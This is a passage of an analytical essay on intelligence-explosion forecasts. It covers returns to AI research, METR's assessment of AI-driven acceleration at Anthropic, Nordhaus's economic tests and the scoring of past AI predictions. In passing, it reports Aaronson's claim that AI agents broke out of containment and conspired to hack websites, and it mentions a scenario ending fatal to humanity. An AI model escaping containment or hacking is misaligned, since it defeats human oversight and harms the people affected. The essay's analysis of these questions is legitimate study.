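He then asked which observations could help choose between them. Some observations favour the fizzle. Chess programs gain about the same number of rating points each time their computing power is multiplied by a fixed amount, so each equal gain takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

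Other observations point the opposite way. Intel's research spending rose exponentially, but the power of its chips rose faster. By Yudkowsky's figures, better software made a later chess program about 500 rating points stronger than Deep Blue on roughly a fifth of the computing power, although his figure for Deep Blue seems to leave out its special-purpose chess chips. His favourite evidence is human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on further brain development don't seem to have fallen sharply.

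There are so many precedents that people can pick the one that suits them. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry, and an online commenter chose past beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He prefers to look for causes, such as the engineers' work behind Moore's law. He proposed that each side write its assumptions as curves relating investment to results, and say which historical facts would rule those curves out. Researchers could then compare all the positions in a common model.

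Yudkowsky expected such a model to predict an explosion, because he thought history had already ruled out most regular curves that don't produce one. That is an informal judgement, and the evolutionary evidence behind it is weaker than he needs. Natural selection was not directed at building intelligence, and only a lineage that became intelligent can study how it did so, which may make the path look easier than it was.

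Yudkowsky was much less confident about timing: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated the computing power needed to match a brain. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, earlier than he had predicted, but human-level AI did not appear. Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman gave median estimates of the date that differed by forty-five years.

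### Forecasting an event without precedent

People who can't agree on a date can still make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens first. Suppose two forecasters each think there is a 50% chance that a company's progress will double in speed within a year if AI takes over nine-tenths of its research. One gives that level of automation an 80% chance by 2030, and the other gives it 20%. If progress can't double without it, their overall probabilities of a doubling are 40% and 10%. The whole difference comes from how soon they expect automation, so they know to investigate that. However, nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met.

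Reasoning from an assumption can also reveal consequences that people would otherwise miss. At a summit at OpenAI in August 2026, mathematicians agreed to assume that AI would become robustly superhuman at their subject. Litt (2026) then told a story in *The End of Mathematics* in which mathematical progress stalls anyway, and stressed that it was "not a prediction".

Splitting a claim into parts, as Chalmers does with his premises, lets people check each part against different evidence. A reader might give his first premise 90%, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 60% if both are. Multiplying these gives about 43% for superintelligence by this route, though there may be other routes. The method can also mislead, because a sceptic who lists enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. A commenter in the Bostrom reading group suggested that people overestimate the difficulty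 of easy tasks, so dividing a problem into ten easy pieces can make it look harder than it is.

A scenario presents the steps as a story. The best-known example is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company month by month as AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent. It has two endings, one of which is fatal to humanity.

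The detail helps readers to picture abstract events, but each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. If a story contains ten events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which people who pictured where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping became more optimistic about when they would finish, and less accurate.

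"AI 2027" was so detailed that it was almost certain to be wrong somewhere, even if its main dates were accurate. The same is true of an equally detailed story in which AI progress gradually stops. A mistaken detail doesn't refute the outline of either story, and convincing details are no extra reason to believe it.

Scenarios are more useful as lists of warning signs, provided people write the signs down in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge without warning. By his account, they said they would start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites, and solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. He says all this has now happened, and he scorns people who respond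 by naming a new sign.

His complaint is a fair criticism of anyone who named those signs and then ignored them. But the signs are evidence for an explosion only to the extent that they would be less likely if none were coming, and someone who expected AI to improve steadily for fifty years might also have expected it to solve famous problems along the way.

### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) assesses three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after that. He sympathises with what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do anything human minds do, but he knows of no decisive argument for this position. He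 thinks the sceptics' arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual than these claims suggest.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, holds that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the writer Ramez Naam's argument that AI can automate only short stretches of research and that each further gain will require many more resources. Others go further. Chollet thought the notion of an intelligence explosion made no sense, and Hattiangadi saw no rational basis for forecasting one.

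Agreement that intelligence will rise settles less than Williams's title suggests. Intelligence rises in every row of the table above, yet one row describes an explosion and another a steady climb. The lack of a knockdown argument against an explosion doesn't favor the forecast, since nobody has one for it either. Williams himself starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. His argument is strongest against people who plan as though the forecast were certainly false.

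### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, mainly because of how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he thought it was at least most of a decade away. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Williams reports that within days of Patel's essay, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

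Patel thinks AI improved so suddenly because computers can check answers in mathematics, which lets a model practise thousands of times. He argues that AI research is similar, because a researcher can get a numerical score for a new training method by testing how well the resulting model predicts text it has never seen. He even thinks AI research suits machines better than mathematics does, since AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

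The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. His reply works if better AI needs only persistence and new combinations of known ideas, but not if the next advance needs a new concept. People can be slow to recognise new concepts. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed in an interview how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough.

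Cindy Wu raised the separate objection that before a machine can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures what people want and that the machine can't cheat. She thinks this is most of the work of building general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several scores, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that methods invented for one task often help with others. For example, researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images.

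These examples show that some useful scores exist, but not that a machine could raise its scores in AI research as quickly as in mathematics. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes. A company may need a training run of three months or more to find out whether a method works at full scale, which Chan and colleagues list among the obstacles to rapid progress. Researchers save time by testing ideas on small models first, but some methods that help a small model don't help a large one. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore depends on how well small tests predict the results of large ones.

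## Whether AI progress can and does feed on itself

Good's loop requires each improvement in AI to lead to the next at least as quickly as the one before. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks forecasters have assumed this kind of growth without much argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that they would then keep improving themselves at an accelerating pace until they were far more intelligent than people.

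He considers even a doubling of intelligence every two years too slow to count as an explosion. In Bostrom's illustrative model, intelligence rises a thousandfold in less than eighteen months.

### Fishing in a pond that nobody restocks

Thorstad's most important reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (after inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip designers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad doesn't think AI systems doing research would escape the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

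He also expects bottlenecks, much as Kelly does, because whatever engineers can't speed up will hold back the whole process. Chips face physical limits, since some parts of a transistor are only about ten atoms wide. A new chip factory also costs billions of dollars.

Another doubt is whether performance improves as fast as computing power grows. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

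Because the forecast is so extraordinary, Thorstad puts the burden of proof on its supporters and argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom meets it. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the difference between Turing and an average person. That comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it is weak evidence about growth after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed one.

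Bostrom gave several reasons why AI might stay easy to improve. One was that a machine could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might be enough, which Thorstad regards as a restatement of the forecast. In arguing for explosive growth, Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. The eighteenfold rise in chip research contradicts the assumption of constant effort.

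Thorstad is right that one comparison and a misread trend can't support a forecast of this size. But his evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't count against an explosion as much as he suggests. In the chip industry, his main example, effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about twenty-one times over that period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Transistors don't design chips, so progress didn't explode. If they had designed them, their numbers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work.

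### Doing a task and getting better at it

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raised an objection that Thorstad doesn't make. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within thirty or forty years but doubted that it would improve explosively. He thought forecasters confused the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing tasks. For example, neural networks had become very good at recognising speech, but this had not improved their training method, which people had improved slowly. People are also much better at learning a particular skill than at learning how to learn.

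Walsh saw no reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point either. A machine may have to be far more intelligent than its designers before it can improve on their work, whereas forecasters often expect machine intelligence to grow rapidly soon after it matches ours. He also pointed out that some problems have no general solution, and that the computation needed for others grows too fast for any increase in computing power to keep up.

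In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement were possible. He conceded that nobody knows whether it is, and said Walsh's point about getting better at tasks was probably the strongest objection. He argued convincingly that a machine doesn't have to solve the unsolvable problems to be superintelligent, because plenty of hard problems do have solutions.

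Yampolskiy also noted that shrinking gains can add up without limit. The sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$ eventually passes any number you choose. Diminishing returns therefore don't have to lead to a ceiling, but this doesn't support a forecast of an explosion, because the sum grows very slowly. It needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, and over 270 million to reach 20. A machine whose intelligence grew like this would keep improving forever, but so slowly that it would soon seem to have stopped.

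Walsh's evidence is now outdated. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Companies now train AI systems to do AI research and measure how well they do it. Whether this ability is enough for an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

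### The condition for runaway growth

Researchers describe this balance with the returns to research, or $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency means how much AI a given amount of computing power can train or run. If $r$ is 2, doubling all the research done so far makes software four times as efficient, while if $r$ is 0.5, it makes software about 1.4 times as efficient.

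Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of computing power doesn't matter to the results, except that it limits how many AI researchers a company can run. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of these researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more work than the last one, by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes

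$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. The table starts each case with a first doubling of twelve months.

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | Keeps speeding up |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | Keeps slowing down |

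With $r$ at 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. In reality, $r$ would eventually have to fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on the same chips.

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table. Even in the first, each doubling takes 41% more work than the one before. Thorstad's fishing pond analogy is therefore compatible with an explosion, as long as research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. His point about linear performance doesn't rule one out either. If every doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to a chess rating, then with $r$ at 2, successive gains of that size still take 12, 8.5 and 6 months.

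### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback might well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Both later helped write Chan and colleagues' paper, which relies mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

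The small difference between 1.2 and 1.9 also has a large effect. By the formula above, if $r$ is 1.9, progress becomes ten times faster after about seven doublings, when software is roughly 130 times as efficient as at the start. If $r$ is 1.2, it takes about twenty doublings, or a millionfold improvement. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on existing chips. If the room for improvement runs out first, progress may not speed up dramatically, even if a forecaster is right that $r$ is above 1.

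Chan and colleagues calculate that, if $r$ stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before it.

Part of that speed comes from a questionable figure: on the averages they use, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of research by about 2.6. But they also warn that extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work, which should make the figure less than 2. If twice as many researchers simply worked twice as fast, then with the same $r$ of about 1.4, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. Progress would take almost two years to become ten times faster, which is still very quick. The more serious doubt is whether $r$ is above 1 at all.

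The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring areas. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so $r$ could be higher. But the data come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some of what looks like better software may be due to more chips. The transformer, for instance, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If the number of AI researchers grew but the number of chips did not, $r$ could therefore be lower than the historical estimates.

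### Whether experiments need more chips

The formula assumes that researchers don't need more computing power for their experiments. Whether they do is probably the most important technical disagreement about a software explosion, because a data centre is harder to copy than a program.

If a useful experiment needs a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, a company whose chips could complete four of those runs a year can do 400 experiments instead. Hiring a million AI researchers wouldn't raise that number. Better software doesn't remove the limit, because it improves the experiments and the large training runs by the same factor. The researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, but they would still have to run them.

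If small experiments are good enough, however, the limit on chips hardly matters. A company can run thousands of small experiments on the chips that one large experiment would use, and more efficient software lets it run more of them every year.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer that question with data on staff and computing power at four AI companies. Their answer depended on what they assumed about the size of experiments. If experiments can stay the same size, researchers seem able to make up for a shortage of chips. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, researchers are almost no substitute for chips, and the data suggest that a software explosion can't happen.

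Chan and colleagues don't know which assumption is right. Researchers can already predict how some large models will perform from much smaller ones. As in Patel's comparison with mathematics, it is unclear whether researchers can also use small tests to tell which methods will work at full scale. AI companies could help answer this by reporting how often methods that succeeded in small tests also succeeded in large ones.

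The supply of AI researchers, by contrast, is unlikely to be the problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's current chips could run the equivalent of about twenty million researchers if AI systems reached expert level and cost no more to run than they do now. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers, so full automation would enormously increase the workforce even before the software improved.

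### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI progress has started to feed on itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

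Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

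METR was confident that the company had not simply been increasing its training compute faster. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

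Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together. METR's judgement is still worth a good deal, because it takes no payment for such work and had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to take the 80% on trust.

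It would be a mistake to picture researchers who are simply twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be helping them much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Better models come partly from better software and partly from more computing power. If only software has sped up, it must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
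2. Better software depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the company has no extra chips for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. However, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on her second step. More output in one part of a job also doesn't show how much faster the whole job gets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. If they used to spend half their time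 writing code, and the rest of the job still took as long, they would be only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

Cotra's reasoning makes current AI look very impressive, but it also supports a sceptical argument. If it takes ten times the labour to make progress twice as fast, limited computing power is already slowing researchers down. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and the historical estimates of $r$ come from a period when both were growing at the same rate, an $r$ of 1.9 would fall to 0.95 once only labour could grow, and progress would gradually slow. On the same assumptions, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require a measured $r$ above 2.

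### Evidence that points the other way

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded less cautious in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer work, or using the phrase for any help that AI gives its developers. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, so the October report remains the better guide to what had happened by then.

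The two companies' results can both be right. The companies may have measured progress differently, and Anthropic may have handed more of its research to AI. The contrast still shows that having AI write most of the code is not enough to speed up progress.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the harder skill of inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked AI models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen, and none of them succeeded.

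This evidence comes from one method and a handful of models, but it fits Walsh's worry that being good at AI tasks is different from finding better ways to make AI. It also fits METR's finding, because a company can speed up a great deal by having AI run and debug experiments that people thought of. For an intelligence explosion, AI would have to supply the ideas too, unless, as Patel expects, persistence can take their place.

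Ramez Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's figures from Anthropic have since made that claim hard to defend, at least for one company. His argument about diminishing returns has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agreed in November that progress had sped up, but found that each further unit of progress cost more research money than the last. According to Smith, they also fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

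Both sides of the dispute should expect rising costs, since ideas get harder to find even when $r$ is 2. Rising costs count against an explosion only if the difficulty is growing faster than AI can add researchers. They are a more direct problem for forecasters who expect companies to keep buying chips. A company can't keep doubling its spending for long, so if each gain needs much more computing power, progress will slow when the money runs short.

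### Why one fast year is not enough

Some readers took METR's report as a sign that the explosion was close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away by a naive extrapolation, and stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Cotra likewise says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both are right to call the extrapolation naive, because progress can double in speed for a year whether $r$ is above or below 1.

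To see how, suppose $r$ is only 0.5, and that with human researchers the next doubling of software efficiency would take twelve months. If AI then takes over the research and does ten times as much, the first doubling takes about 1.2 months. Each later doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the next three take 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. During the first year the company gets more than three doublings instead of one, which looks very much like an intelligence explosion. But the fifth doubling takes about nineteen months, which is slower than before AI took over.

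Handing research over to AI produces a burst of progress, but a company can do it only once. Anthropic was partway through this in 2026, when the share of research that AI did under light supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Progress should speed up during the handover even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Once AI does all the research, the workforce can grow only through better software or more chips.

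By the same reasoning, Google DeepMind's result doesn't refute the forecast. If people still do much of a company's research, the loop isn't closed, so a steady pace doesn't show that $r$ is below 1. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion by September 2026, though they expect newer systems to be getting close.

Researchers could learn something about $r$ before full automation by comparing the growth of research effort, counting both human and AI labour, with the growth of software efficiency. Suppose cumulative effort rises eightfold over two years, which is three doublings, while efficiency rises fourfold, which is two. Then $r$ is about 0.67, even if AI had never progressed faster. If efficiency rises sixteenfold instead, $r$ is about 1.33. Researchers would also have to allow for growth in computing power, or they would attribute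 gains from chips to software.

METR's headline number can't replace this calculation, because it measures how fast a benchmark score rose, not how much labour went into the rise or how much more efficient the software became. Chan and colleagues point out that to estimate $r$, outsiders would need to know how AI companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. A later test would be simpler. If AI does nearly all the research, the stock of chips barely grows and each doubling still takes less time than the last, then $r$ is above 1.

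### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, showed how to make this kind of forecast testable. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether cheaper computing and better AI would make economic growth accelerate without limit. Thorstad thinks the claim that they would is separate from the one he attacks, is weaker, and deserves serious consideration.

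Nordhaus argued that the answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things, especially human labour. If it replaces them poorly, people spend a shrinking share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the things that computers can't provide hold back the whole economy. A haircut, for example, takes about as long as it did a century ago. But if computing replaces labour easily, it does a growing share of the work, and growth keeps speeding up.

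He then worked out what economists should see in the data if the second story were true. Among other things:

- productivity should grow faster and faster
- owners of capital, such as machines and software, should receive a rising share of national income, which eventually approaches all of it
- the stock of capital should grow ever faster compared with output
- information technology should make up a rising share of that capital

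Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near" after American data failed most of his tests. Productivity growth, in particular, was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away or more. For illustration, if capital received 40% of income and gained half a percentage point a year, it would take 120 years to reach 100%.

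His data end before the AI boom of the 2020s. They are good evidence against the view that an economic singularity was already under way by then, but weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do most office work. A trend that would take a century at its old pace could take much less time if AI sped it up. Economists can check whether it has by rerunning the same tests on newer data.

Some of the signs could also mislead on their own. Capital's share of income can rise, for example, because a few large firms face little competition. Using several tests together helps to rule out such explanations. A singularity should raise both capital's share and productivity growth, so a rising capital share with weak productivity growth looks more like market power.

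The tests would be slow to detect an intelligence explosion in software. An AI company could improve its models tenfold in a year before other businesses had worked out how to use them, and the national accounts would show little of it. Someone who forecasts an explosion inside AI companies therefore needs measurements from inside those companies, such as the time each doubling of software efficiency takes. But people who say the singularity has already reached the economy can't appeal to this delay. On Nordhaus's account, the Collisons should have been able to point to accelerating productivity as well as a surge in new businesses.

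## How dated forecasts have turned out

People have been setting dates for intelligent machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Anyone can score a forecast that names an outcome and a deadline. If the forecaster also gave a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

$$(p-o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A sceptic who says 2% and is wrong gets the same score as a believer who says 98% and is wrong.

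### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965, Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. He didn't give an exact probability, so we can't tell how far off he was. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 55% would score 0.30, only a little worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss, while 90% would score 0.81. His dates also moved later, from 1978 in his 1962 essay to about 1993 or 1994 in a 1970 paper.

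Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) reported that friends were asking whether the world was on schedule, and he kept the same dates. His thirty-year deadline for having the means to create superhuman intelligence passed in 2023, but he didn't say what would count as having the means. Nobody had a method that worked by then, but he may have been right if he meant enough computing power, since supercomputers had reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's power by 2008.

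Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 are also still unresolved. In 2002 he backed the first by betting the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, a sceptic, $10,000 that a computer would pass a strict version of Turing's conversation test by 2029. They wrote down the rules in advance, which should make the bet much easier to settle than most arguments about human-level AI.

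In a 1999 book, Kurzweil made detailed predictions about 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade both sets. Their grades for 2009 were split about evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for ten-year predictions. For 2019, 34 people made 3,078 judgements on 105 predictions and rated more than half of the predictions strongly wrong, according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

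Kurzweil rated his own predictions for 2009 as 86% correct. Some of the gap between his score and outside scores comes from loose wording. A discussion of the earlier grading, *Assessing Kurzweil*, points out that whether a vague prediction counts as basically true depends on how charitable the reader is. Many of his predictions also made several claims at once. One reader who required every part to be right gave him 10–20%, but admitted that Kurzweil would score higher if each sentence counted separately. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports the same difficulty in scoring him.

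Kurzweil's record at a distance of twenty years is poor, and 2029 was twenty-four years away when he published *The Singularity Is Near*. His record is a reason not to accept the date on his authority alone. It is weaker evidence that the date is wrong, because the grades given to his predictions don't distinguish one that came true four years late from one that will never come true.

### Always twenty years away

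The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 and reissued the review in October 2026 with a subtitle saying that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. This is an old joke about both technologies, and in 2012 Armstrong and Sotala checked whether it was true of AI.

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between fifteen and twenty-five years after the prediction. They also reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, and that current predictions looked just like the ones that had already failed. Critics often cited the finding about experts because it suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about when AI would arrive.

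In 2016 AI Impacts noticed that the published data behind Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for how each person had reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry, and they agreed that they had made an error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, the groups did differ, with futurists and people trying to build general AI expecting it sooner than other AI researchers did. Most of the dates were still in the future, so the data can't show which group was more accurate. The error did not affect the finding that forecasts clustered at fifteen to twenty-five years ahead.

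Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later examined five predictions closely, instead of tallying many, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Their cases included Kurzweil's 1999 book and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI in the 1960s. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident.

Kurzweil has never moved his date for human-level AI, 2029. It was twenty-four years away in 2005 and is about three years away now. Whatever else is wrong with his forecasts, the joke that fusion power is always decades away doesn't fit this one.

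Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, recalls that Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him by post, about as long as a book from America would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. In his review, he argued that technology seemed to be accelerating only to people whose lives centred on computers. He wrote that progress elsewhere had become very slow, and that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier. That is still a fair description of transport. He was less accurate about chips, reporting that the industry had plans for two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. A typical chip then had hundreds of millions of transistors, and the best chips of 2022 had over a hundred billion.

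Quiggin set no deadlines, though, so nobody can give the review a score. "Postponed" is as hard to refute as "coming soon".

### The 2022 tournament

The best test of both sides so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for probabilities on 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. The group included experts in the subjects and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

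One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

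| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, so both did very badly. The ratio of their probabilities is more informative. The experts gave a gold medal a probability of 8.6%, which is 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. An observer who began with even odds on which group understood AI better should therefore, after the gold medal, put about 79% on the experts. The other three results also favor the experts, but they aren't independent confirmations, because someone who thought AI would improve slowly would have got all four wrong for the same reason.

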